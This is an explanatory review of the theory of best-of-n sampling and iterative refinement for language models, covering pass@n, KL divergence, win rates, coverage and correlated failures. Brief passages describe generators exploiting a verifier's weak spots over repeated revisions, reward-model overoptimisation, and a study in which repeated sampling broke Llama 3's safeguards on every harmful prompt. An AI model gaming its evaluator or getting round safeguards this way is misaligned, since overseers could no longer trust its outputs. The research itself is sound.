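# Unrealistic assumptions in theories of best-of-n sampling and refinement

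## What are best-of-n and refinement, and what do theories of them assume?

Best-of-n sampling and refinement improve a language model's answers by using more computation when it answers, without changing its weights. In best-of-n, the model answers the same prompt n times, an evaluator scores the answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In refinement, the model writes one answer and then revises it over several rounds, with or without feedback on what is wrong. Mathematical theories of both methods predict how success grows with the number of answers or rounds, and where it levels off or falls. The theories sometimes disagree even on whether more answers or rounds help or hurt, and much of the difference in their predictions comes from their assumptions about the answers and the evaluator.

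### The basic terms

The base model is the language model that produces the candidate answers. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The true reward is the quality that somebody actually wants from an answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) treat it as a function that gives each pair of prompt and answer a number between zero and some maximum. Their examples are the correctness of a proof and the helpfulness of a chat reply.

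People running the method usually cannot look up the true reward, so they use an evaluator instead. A reward model is an evaluator that gives a numerical score and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A verifier is an evaluator that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker, or another language model acting as judge.

It is less clear that a true reward exists for a chat reply than for a proof. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that if people only report which of two answers they prefer, their reports contain at most an ordering. The numerical rewards come from a modelling convention, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in score into probabilities of being preferred. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate, the probability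 that the selected answer beats an answer from a comparison model, with ties counting half.

### The two procedures

Best-of-n takes three steps:

1. Draw n answers to one prompt from the base model, each independently of the others.
2. Score every answer with the evaluator.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Huang and colleagues define the algorithm this way, as do Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. A verifier does not rank answers, so step 3 needs a rule for ties. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses the version that returns one of the accepted answers at random, and counts the attempt as a failure if the verifier accepted none.

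Refinement is a loop. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, gave it a form that many later systems resemble:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. An evaluator examines the answer and writes feedback. In Self-Refine this is the same model under a different prompt.
3. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, the loop returns the current answer.
4. Otherwise the model receives the prompt, the earlier work and the feedback, writes a revised answer, and the loop goes back to step 2.

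In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that the loop is slow and that a closed formula exists, and the revised program uses the formula. Refinement methods differ in how much the model sees. Madaan and colleagues put all earlier answers and feedback into the prompt. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show the model only its latest answer and ask the question again.

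### One problem, ten draws

Suppose the base model solves a certain problem 20% of the time. Best-of-n draws ten answers and passes them to a checker that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The method fails only if all ten answers are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so it succeeds about 89% of the time.

Pass@n, the probability that at least one of n answers is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. If p is 20%, pass@n is 36% with two answers, 67% with five and 99% with twenty. Each additional answer raises pass@n by less than the one before it.

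The arithmetic is short, but it uses four assumptions:

1. The draws are independent and share one known success rate. Otherwise nobody could multiply 0.8 by itself ten times. Iyengar writes the independence down as a formal assumption and makes it conditional on the task. The condition matters, because problems differ in difficulty and the formula does not hold for an average success rate across them. The rate also has to come from somewhere. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, avoid the need for it by generating a large pool of answers to each problem, counting the correct ones, and computing how often a random subset of n would include at least one.
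2. The checker never errs. Ten draws make it likely that a right answer exists somewhere in the pool. Only a perfect checker turns that into the claim that the returned answer is right. Iyengar splits success into the probability that a correct candidate exists and the probability that the verifier selects it if it does; the example sets the latter to one, although real checkers pass some wrong answers and reject some right ones.
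3. The checker does not change. The calculation gives it the same reliability on the tenth answer as on the first. For a single batch of ten from one model this hardly looks like an assumption. It becomes one when the same checker serves a different base model, or a model that has learned from its verdicts.
4. Checks cost nothing, and there is no limit on them. The example counts ten draws and leaves out ten checks. In the framework of Huang and colleagues, one query buys an answer together with its score, so the two never have separate prices. Iyengar charges nothing for running tests but prices a call to a judge model at one generation. At that price a budget of ten pays for five checked draws, and the 89% falls to 67%.

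### The same four places in a refinement loop

Yang and colleagues describe refinement by the probability that a revision keeps a right answer right and the probability that it corrects a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, the first probability is 100%. Accuracy after t revisions is then 1 − (1 − c)^t × (1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the first answer and c is the second probability.

If the first answer has a 20% chance of being correct and each revision has a 20% chance of repairing a wrong answer, the chance of reaching a correct answer within nine revisions is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, the same as for ten separate draws. In this calculation, a revision is equivalent to another draw if it repairs a wrong answer as often as a new attempt would succeed.

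In theories of refinement, the assumption that samples are independent and share one success rate becomes the assumption that the repair rate is constant. If the first revision has a 20% chance of fixing a wrong answer, the ninth must have the same chance, even though the model may well be stuck if its answer is still wrong after eight revisions. In the design of Yang and colleagues, the model sees only its latest answer, so it cannot react to older ones. This does not guarantee that wrong answers in round nine are as easy to repair as those in round one. Self-Refine lacks even this partial protection because it shows the model the full history.

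In refinement, the perfect checker must recognise a right answer, so that the loop leaves it alone, and notice a wrong one, so that the model has a reason to change it. Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine barely helped on grade-school mathematics, raising ChatGPT's solve rate from 74.8% to 75.0% and leaving GPT-3.5's unchanged, while the same procedure brought large gains in tasks such as dialogue. They traced the weak result to undetected errors, since for 94% of the problems ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source reported whether the current answer was wrong, the gains rose above 5%. The models are old and the exact figures have dated, but the experiment isolates the assumption well because only the error signal improved and the reviser stayed the same.

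Assuming that a verifier stays equally reliable is a much stronger assumption in a refinement loop than in a single batch of draws, because in a loop the model writes each new answer using the verifier's response to the last one. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes how revision in response to past verdicts can amount to a search for the verifier's weak spots, so a verifier that is reliable on isolated answers can accumulate false acceptances over a run. This can happen even if the verifier's code and weights stay the same, because the kind of answer it has to judge changes.

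Refining an answer nine times, with written feedback before each revision, takes nineteen model calls that must run one after another, whereas ten separate samples can be drawn in parallel. Madaan and colleagues ran at most four iterations of refinement.

### When a false assumption matters

Calling an assumption unrealistic does not settle much. Some assumptions are true by construction. When software samples ten answers from a fixed model to a fixed prompt, with fresh random numbers each time, the draws are independent by design. A proof checker for the formal language Lean is similarly close to a perfect verifier when the goal is a valid proof of a formal statement, because success then means that the checker accepts the proof.

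Other assumptions are false but harmless at small n. Iyengar shows that a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most n times its false-positive rate, compared with one that never does. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, ten draws lose at most one percentage point, so a theorem that assumes a perfect verifier is still nearly right. At ten thousand draws the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Beirami and colleagues found a similar problem with a widely used formula for how far best-of-n moves from the base model. The formula is accurate only when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n draws, a condition that an earlier derivation did not state.

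Assumptions are dangerous when their failure reverses a theory's conclusion. If best-of-n selects answers by their true reward, drawing more answers can never hurt. Huang and colleagues replace the true reward with a reward model that is accurate on average over the base model's answers, and prove that best-of-n can then get worse once n passes a critical size. A larger pool is more likely to contain a rare answer whose score is far too high, and best-of-n picks the highest score. It can therefore be better to stop early than to draw as many answers as the budget allows. They also observed performance rise and then fall as n grew on grade-school math problems.

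Theories can also reach opposite conclusions about best-of-n when they measure error and success differently. Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-n is in general suboptimal, even at the best choice of n. Sriraman and Block measured the reward model's errors by pairwise comparisons and success by win rate, and found well-tuned best-of-n optimal. They call the earlier suboptimality an artifact of its assumptions. (Block is an author of both papers.) Even in their setting, performance gets worse when n is too large.

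Whether the four assumptions are reasonable depends on the setting. For example, the assumption that the checker never errs is true by construction when Lean checks a proof, harmless when a good test suite checks ten programs, and badly misleading when a learned reward model scores a thousand chat replies.

### What an idealised theorem is still good for

A theorem with unrealistic assumptions can still set a limit on what real methods achieve. No selector can return a right answer that is missing from the pool, so pass@n is an upper bound for any method of choosing among the same n answers. Brown and colleagues made this comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, using answers from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, pass@n rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The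 gap of 57 percentage points at 10,000 draws is due to selection, because the pool nearly always contained a right answer. Researchers need the idealised figure to tell whether to work on the generator or the evaluator.

The calculation for refinement can also serve as a benchmark. If a base model is right 20% of the time and the checker is perfect, ten independent draws will include a correct answer 89% of the time. A refinement loop that does better than this after nine revisions must be getting something from the earlier answers that new draws would not provide, while a loop that does worse is wasting revisions. The pass@n bound does not apply to refinement, since a revision can produce an answer that ten draws from the base model would hardly ever contain.

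### Why the question reaches beyond single answers

Developers also use both methods to select training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes it, a model produces several answers, a verifier selects the correct ones, and the model trains on those. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n outputs to train Llama 2. *RubricHub* (2026) applies best-of-n to open-ended questions: several models answer, every answer is rated against a scoring guide, and the highest-scoring one above a threshold becomes training data. An evaluator's error in selecting training data can do more harm than one that gives a single user a bad answer, because the next model is trained to imitate the bad answer.

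Some failed answers can be revised instead of discarded. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives an exact relation: the share of prompts that end with a usable answer is the share solved at the first attempt plus the share that revision repairs after a failed first attempt. If 20% of first attempts succeed and revision repairs 20% of failures, the success rate rises from 20% to 36%, and the expected number of attempts per usable answer falls from 5 to about 2.8. But four in five attempts now include a revision. If a revision takes as much compute as a new draw, the average attempt takes 1.8 generations, and a usable answer still takes 5 generations on average. In that case, revision saves compute only if it repairs failures more often than a new draw would succeed.

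A refinement loop can also be part of training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator revises its answers in response to a verifier with frozen weights, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer matches the known solution. Accuracy at the end of the loop rose by 33% in relative terms. First-attempt accuracy, without the verifier, rose by roughly 30%, even for a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. A theory that treats the success rate of a single draw as fixed cannot account for this first-attempt gain, because training with the loop changed the base model.

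## What can be proved when the reward is known exactly?

Suppose that the evaluator reports the true reward of every answer without using any resources. If the draws are also independent, we can calculate with simple arithmetic how often best-of-n beats the base model and how far it moves from that model. We can also prove that hardly any other method wins more often for the same movement. Much of the mathematical work on best-of-n starts from this case.

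### Win rate and KL divergence after n draws

If no two answers have the same reward, the answer that best-of-n selects beats one fresh answer from the base model with probability n/(n + 1). This win rate is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. The n candidates and the fresh answer are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Best-of-n wins when the highest-reward answer is one of its n candidates.

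The KL divergence measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. Researchers watch it because a small divergence suggests that the model has kept the abilities that the reward does not measure. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each answer by its rank u, the probability that a fresh draw from the base model has a lower reward. If rewards are continuous and never tie, the rank of a base-model draw is uniform between 0 and 1.
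2. Best-of-n returns the highest of n ranks. All n fall below u with probability u^n, so the selected rank has density n·u^(n−1), while a base-model draw has density 1.
3. Average the logarithm of the ratio of these densities over the selected answers. This gives log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

The result is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. It is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. For large n it is close to log n − 1, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats.

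Neither formula depends on the prompt, the model or the reward function. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the same holds for any method that reweights the base model's answers by rank.

### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

For several years, papers used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has only two possible answers, equally likely, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if it draws it n times in a row, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the better answer's probability rises from one half towards one, so the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

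| n | KL formula (nats) | Exact KL, two answers (nats) | n/(n + 1) | Exact win rate, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94.1% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 99.9% | 75.0% |

The win rate stops at 75% because the base model also gives the better answer half the time, and those ties count half.

The formula fails because it treats rank as continuous. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many answers, so rank increases in steps, each equal to the probability of one answer. Beirami and colleagues proved that the true divergence in this finite case never exceeds the formula's value.

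*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives another proof, which shows where the difference comes from. Any reward can be written as an increasing function of an exponential random variable. The KL divergence between the largest of n such variables and a single one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Turning the variables back into rewards and answers can merge different values into one, and merging can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. The formula is exact if nothing merges, meaning that every answer has its own reward and the rewards fill a continuous range.

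Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base model give the same answer. If that probability is one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats at n = 16. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, which is large compared with the 5.91 nats the formula gives. The bound on the win-rate formula's error is smaller, at (n − 1)/2 times the same probability, or 0.05 percentage points at n = 1,000.

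Short factual answers tend to repeat across draws, while long free-form ones rarely do. Beirami and colleagues tested the small model Gemma 9B IT on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the KL formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

These error bounds also assume that different answers have different rewards. A reward for correctness badly violates this assumption because it gives every right answer one and every wrong answer zero, so answers tie even if every sampled text is different. If a base model solves a problem 20% of the time and best-of-10 breaks ties at random, the divergence is 1.12 nats rather than the formula's 1.40, and the win rate is 85% rather than the 91% given by n/(n + 1). For any n, the divergence cannot exceed log 5, about 1.61 nats, and the win rate cannot exceed 90%. Mroueh's upper bound still applies because its proof allows several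 answers to share a reward.

Beirami and colleagues proposed a better estimator. It needs only ε, the probability that the base model gives to the selected answer:

(1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε)

If nε is small, the estimator is close to the old formula. If nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the divergence of a method that always returns that one answer. For two equally likely answers and n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats and the old formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.46.

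Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimator never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials were consistent with this. The estimate can vary a lot between batches if a rare answer with a high reward appears in only some of them.

### Could another method do better at the same divergence?

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a formula for how far best-of-n drifts from the base model does not show how close it comes to the best possible method. Gui and colleagues therefore asked which distribution has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from that model.

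An answer's chance of beating a fresh draw is its rank u, so the task is to raise the average rank within a KL budget. The optimal method multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where the budget determines c. Best-of-n uses the factor n·u^(n−1). At the same KL divergence, the two methods' win rates always differ by less than one percentage point. At the divergence of best-of-2, the optimal method wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At the divergence of best-of-4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%.

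The proof assumes the reward is known when it equates an answer's chance of winning with its rank, since the two are equal only if the same reward ranks the answers and decides which one wins. It assumes there are no ties when it treats ranks as uniformly distributed. Gui and colleagues show that the result nearly holds with finitely many answers if each is improbable, but they still require every answer to have a different reward.

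The best method for a given divergence need not be the best for a given amount of computation. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a fraction w of draws reaches the threshold, rewind-and-repeat needs 1/w draws on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and wins a fraction 1 − w/2 of comparisons. At the same divergence as best-of-16, it wins slightly less often (92% versus 94%) but needs only 6.3 draws on average instead of 16.

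Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, studied average reward instead of win rate. The optimum is then the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL limit aims for, which multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential function of its reward. They proved that best-of-n approaches this optimum as answers get longer. To do so they assumed that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, and that the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens. The argument runs as follows:

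1. For answers of m tokens, set n = e^(mδ). Both methods then have a divergence of at most δ nats per token.
2. As m grows, the token frequencies in the selected answer converge to those of the optimum, so the average rewards per token converge as well.
3. Any distribution that stays within the KL budget and nearly matches the optimum's reward must be close to the optimum itself.

Step 2 uses the known reward both to select the answer and to measure the result. Ties are common in this setting because reordering the tokens leaves the reward unchanged, but the proof holds if ties are broken at random.

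The number of draws required is a more serious limitation. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs e^10 draws, or about 22,000. The theorem also covers only the divergence per token, so the total divergence between best-of-n and the optimum may still grow with length. Yang and colleagues did find close agreement at ordinary n. In their simulations with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

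Real language models do not draw tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence still holds when the tokens form a Markov chain, so that each depends on what came just before, and the reward splits into local terms.

Mroueh proved that if rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance σ², no method, including best-of-n, can raise the average reward by more than √(2σ² × KL). For rewards that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77, and the limit calculated from the upper bound on its KL is 1.92. The result holds whether or not rewards can tie. It relies on a known reward because the assumption about tails and the conclusion about gains concern the same reward function.

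### Guarantees that need only coverage

Best-of-n can be nearly optimal for its divergence from the base model and still return bad answers if the base model almost never produces good ones. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk with a coverage profile, which compares the base model with any policy that gives good answers. For a number M, the coverage profile is the probability that an answer drawn from this comparison policy is at least M times as likely under that policy as under the base model. A low value is good because it means that the comparison policy's answers are rarely much less likely under the base model.

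Their guarantee is for rewards between 0 and 1. If the coverage profile at M is at most one half and n is at least 2M log(1/ε), the average reward of best-of-n falls short of the comparison policy's by at most the coverage profile plus ε. For example, suppose the comparison policy solves 95% of problems and its coverage profile at M = 100 is 3%. With ε = 1%, 922 draws are enough for best-of-n to solve at least 91%.

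The guarantee works because a large pool almost certainly contains a substitute for an answer from the comparison policy. One could go through the draws and accept each with a probability that depends on how much more likely it is under the comparison policy than under the base model. With the right probabilities, an accepted draw is distributed like an answer from the comparison policy, except for answers that are much less likely under the base model. Each draw has at least a 1 in 2M chance of acceptance, so the chance that all n are rejected is at most ε. Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest true reward, which is at least as good as the accepted one, so it does not need to carry out this procedure or know the comparison policy. This last step fails if the evaluator makes errors. Ties in reward do not affect the argument, which makes no assumption about how the model generates tokens.

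Chen and colleagues also proved a converse. For any base model, comparison policy and n, there is a reward function on which best-of-n falls short of the comparison policy by at least half the coverage profile at 2n. The proof uses a reward of one for answers that are at least 2n times as likely under the comparison policy as under the base model, and zero for all others. The base model's probability of giving a rewarded answer is then at most 1/(2n) of the comparison policy's, so the chance that n draws include one is at most half the comparison policy's chance of giving one in a single draw. If the coverage profile at 2,000 is 20%, best-of-1,000 scores at least 10 percentage points below the comparison policy on this reward.

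Coverage is therefore necessary in the worst case. For a particular reward, a base model that rarely produces the comparison policy's answers can still succeed with other answers, such as a different valid proof of the same theorem.

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. In the training data, 90% of the graphs required one rule for choosing a path and 10% required the opposite rule, and the model could not learn to tell which rule applied. In the second half of training, the model's KL divergence from the training distribution kept improving while its coverage got worse, because it assigned less probability to paths that followed the rarer rule. For large n, the coverage profile predicted pass@n better than KL divergence did. The coverage profile is harder to use outside such experiments because calculating it requires the comparison policy's probabilities,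 which are usually unknown.

### If the score is not the true reward

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting of much of this work as idealised because it assumes that the reward model matches the true reward. The theorems bound the score that best-of-n maximises, or the drift that maximising it causes, but they do not bound the true reward if it differs from that score.

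If a reward model's scores are unrelated to the true reward and rarely tie, best-of-16 still wins about 94% of comparisons when the same reward model judges them. The divergence is at most 1.84 nats, and the trade-off between win rate and divergence is close to optimal. Judged by the true reward, however, the win rate is 50%, no better than a single draw. If the reward model instead ranks all answers in exactly the reverse order of the true reward, the true win rate is 1 in 17, or about 6%.

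Good coverage does not help in either case, because nothing makes best-of-n pick the good answers in its pool. Proving anything about true reward requires an additional assumption about how wrong the reward model can be.

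## Are repeated samples independent?

The theorems about a known reward also assume that the n draws are independent. Draws from one fixed model for one prompt are independent, but results pooled over many problems are not, because each failure is then evidence that the problem is hard. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) describes repeated calls as independent given the success rate on an example, but dependent overall because they share the example.

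### Independent on one problem, dependent across problems

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. The model has a 75% chance of facing a hard task, which it solves 20% of the time, and a 25% chance of facing an easy task, which it solves 80% of the time. Its average success rate is 35%.

Suppose nobody knows which task came up. The first draw succeeds with probability 35%. If it fails, the task is the hard one with probability 92%, and a second draw succeeds with probability 25%. If the first draw succeeds, a second succeeds with probability 54%. The first draw changes what we know about the task but doesn't affect the second draw.

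If both tasks had the average rate of 35%, pass@10 would be 98.7% instead of 91.9%. Using the average rate never underestimates pass@n, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p. The average chance that all n draws fail is at least as large as the chance of failure at the average rate.

The gap is larger on a real benchmark. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that rate, pass@10 would be 96%, but the measured rates of the individual problems give 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so pass@10 could hardly exceed 66% even if ten samples were always enough to solve the rest.

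Shared difficulty also limits how precisely we can estimate success on other problems from a benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu show that for M problems with n draws each, the variance of the average success rate is (V + W/n)/M, where V is the variance of success rates between problems and W is the average of p(1 − p). With the success rates in their example, one draw on each of 1,000 problems gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Ten draws on each of 100 problems give 2.9 points, and more draws on those 100 problems cannot reduce it below 2.6.

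Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that p depends on the whole procedure, so changing the token limit, answer parser or scorer can change the same model's success rate on the same problem. They also note that assuming a fixed rate for each problem is less restrictive than it seems. By a theorem of de Finetti, any infinite sequence of successes and failures whose order carries no information behaves like independent draws at a rate chosen randomly beforehand. A finite batch need not behave this way. For example, every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally likely, but drawing a red card makes the next one less likely to be red.

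### How exponential decay becomes a power law

On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. Brown and colleagues found that the average over a benchmark improves much more slowly, with the negative logarithm of average pass@n roughly proportional to n^(−b) for some constant b. When average pass@n is close to one, this logarithm nearly equals the average failure rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the spread of success rates across problems.

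In the simplest case, the success rates of a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all n draws fail is then exactly 1/(n + 1), or 9% for ten draws and 1% for a hundred. A problem with the average success rate of 50% would remain unsolved after ten draws only 0.1% of the time.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive the general case in *More Bang for the Buck*. If f(p) is the density of success rates p across problems, the average failure rate after n samples is the integral of (1 − p)^n × f(p) over p.

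1. For large n, (1 − p)^n is tiny unless p is around 1/n or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero matters.
2. Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero, with b > 0.
3. Substitute z = np. The term (1 − z/n)^n approaches e^(−z), and a factor n^(−b) comes out of the integral.
4. What remains is C times the gamma function Γ(b), a constant. The failure rate is therefore about C × Γ(b) × n^(−b).

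Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates p across problems behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the result is a power law in n with exponent b (Theorem 3.1). They also prove the converse, that under mild regularity conditions such a power law can arise only if the density has this form near zero (Theorem 3.2). After n draws, the unsolved problems are roughly those with success rates below 1/n. The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with n, but at every n there are still harder problems left.

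The exponent b depends on how many problems are nearly impossible for the model, not on the average success rate. A smaller b means there are more of these problems. Adding easy problems to a benchmark lowers C but leaves b unchanged. Because b depends on both the model and the set of problems, the same model can have a different b on a different benchmark.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) assumes that the chance of failure on a single draw follows a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The failure rate then eventually falls as a power law in the number of draws, with exponent β, which controls how many problems are hard. Levi's fits to the curves of Brown and colleagues gave β of about 0.35 and α between 2 and 20. At an exponent of 0.35, halving the failure rate eventually takes about seven times as many draws.

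The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after n draws. It uses α = 2 and β = 0.35, which give an average success rate of 15%.

| n | Every problem at 15% | Levi's distribution | Levi's distribution, but 10% of problems impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| 10 | 20% | 51% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.00001% | 24% | 31% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 11% | 20% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 14% |

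The failure rate does not always follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues examined repeated attempts to break the safeguards of Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that it fell faster than any power law. Every harmful prompt in the set worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible cases.

### Problems with no chance of success

If the model's success probability is exactly zero on some share of the problems, pass@n cannot exceed the remaining share. Levi's formula includes a factor for this cap. The theorems of Schaeffer and colleagues leave it out because they assume a smooth density, which rules out having a nonzero share of problems at exactly zero. In the last column of the table, the failure rate still falls steadily up to 10,000 draws, but it will level off at 10%.

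It is hard to show that a success probability is zero. Singh and Singh analysed 10,000 draws per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found no success on 87 of 140 programming problems from CodeContests and on 2 of 128 MATH problems. If a problem had a success rate of 3 in 10,000, all 10,000 draws would still fail about 5% of the time. The difference between that rate and zero hardly matters with a hundred draws, but a million draws would almost certainly solve a problem with that rate.

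### Could dependent draws produce the same curve?

Levi also proposed a rival explanation, in which later draws add less because they are correlated with earlier ones. In this model, n draws count as 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/n^κ independent draws, where κ sets how quickly each new draw's contribution shrinks. For κ = 1, a hundred draws count as 5.2 independent ones and a thousand count as 7.5. At this κ, the sum grows like the logarithm of n, so a failure rate that falls exponentially with the sum falls as a power law in n. Levi found that both models fit the measured curves well at large n.

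We cannot tell from an average pass@n curve whether it rises slowly because of hard problems or because of dependent samples. Schaeffer and colleagues found exponential decay on individual problems, but this is weaker evidence for independence than it seems. The standard estimator of pass@n uses only the number of right answers in a pool, not their order, so it produces a nearly exponential curve for any single problem when n is much smaller than the pool. A better reason to attribute the slow rise to hard problems is that the software draws each problem's samples independently.

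### Samples from different models

Mixing samples from two models helps if they fail on different problems. Suppose that each model has a 50% chance per draw of solving each problem in one half of the set, and never solves the other half. Ten draws from one model solve about 50% of the problems. Five draws from each model also solve about 50% if both succeed on the same half, but 73% if their halves are unrelated and 97% if they succeed on opposite halves. The draws on any given problem are independent in all three cases, and only the correlation between the models' success rates across problems differs.

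Measured correlations between models' success rates are high. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B correlate at 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. According to Iyengar, mixing the two would add about 5 percentage points if their success rates were unrelated. The actual gain is 1.6 points, and a statistical model that includes the correlation predicts 2.4. Across pairs of models on MATH and CodeContests, assuming independent failures overstated the gain by up to about 7 points.

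Iyengar proves that, with a perfect verifier, adding a second model helps exactly when it does better than the first, in a suitably weighted average, on the problems the first would still fail. A second model that is weaker overall can therefore help, and a stronger one may add little when the budget is large if it fails on the same problems.

Coding agents also fail on some of the same problems. Iyengar looked at the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. All of them failed on the same 26 issues, so even a perfect choice among the 175 attempts at each issue would leave 5.2% unsolved. The count alone does not show whether these issues are too hard for every system or have faulty tests. Each system made only one attempt per issue, and some might succeed with more.

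### Low diversity without dependence

If a model gives the same answer every time, pass@n equals pass@1 for every n, even though the draws are independent. Repeated answers are therefore not evidence that draws depend on each other.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that pass@n for independent draws depends only on the total probability of right answers. Variety in itself therefore does not affect pass@n. A model that is wrong 80% of the time has the same pass@n whether it repeats one wrong answer or spreads its errors over a thousand. The difference matters for majority voting, which tends to fail if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Variety also matters if a reward model has to choose among several right answers.

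d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured it on tasks with many right answers, such as colouring the points of a graph under given constraints. Their checker identifies which solution an answer contains, so a reworded copy does not count as new. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were valid, but eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of pairs agreed.

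Independent draws can produce such numbers. If a model gave one colouring 97.5% of the time and another 2.5% of the time, two draws would agree 95.1% of the time, and eight draws would contain 1.18 different colourings on average. If a user prefers the rarer colouring, best-of-8 beats a fresh draw only 58% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The formula n/(n + 1), which assumes that answers never tie, gives 89%.

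Larger samples recovered little of the missing variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number known to exist. Their Python tasks had several hundred possible solutions on average, but about 500 draws found between one and four.

More accurate models did not give more varied correct answers. On the three easiest of five difficulty levels, frontier models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, and two correct answers to the same question differed 23% of the time. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters answered only 27% correctly, but its correct answers differed 57% of the time.

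Training is partly why repeated samples resemble each other. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check gives every right answer the same reward, so a solution that is slightly more common at first gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with three such methods on five kinds of task, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

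Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, uncovered more solutions but sometimes reduced accuracy. Mixing answers from two models also uncovered more, because different models converged on different solutions. The benefit of mixing may depend on the task, since *Beyond One Output* (2026) cites studies that found substantial repetition both within and across models on open-ended prompts.

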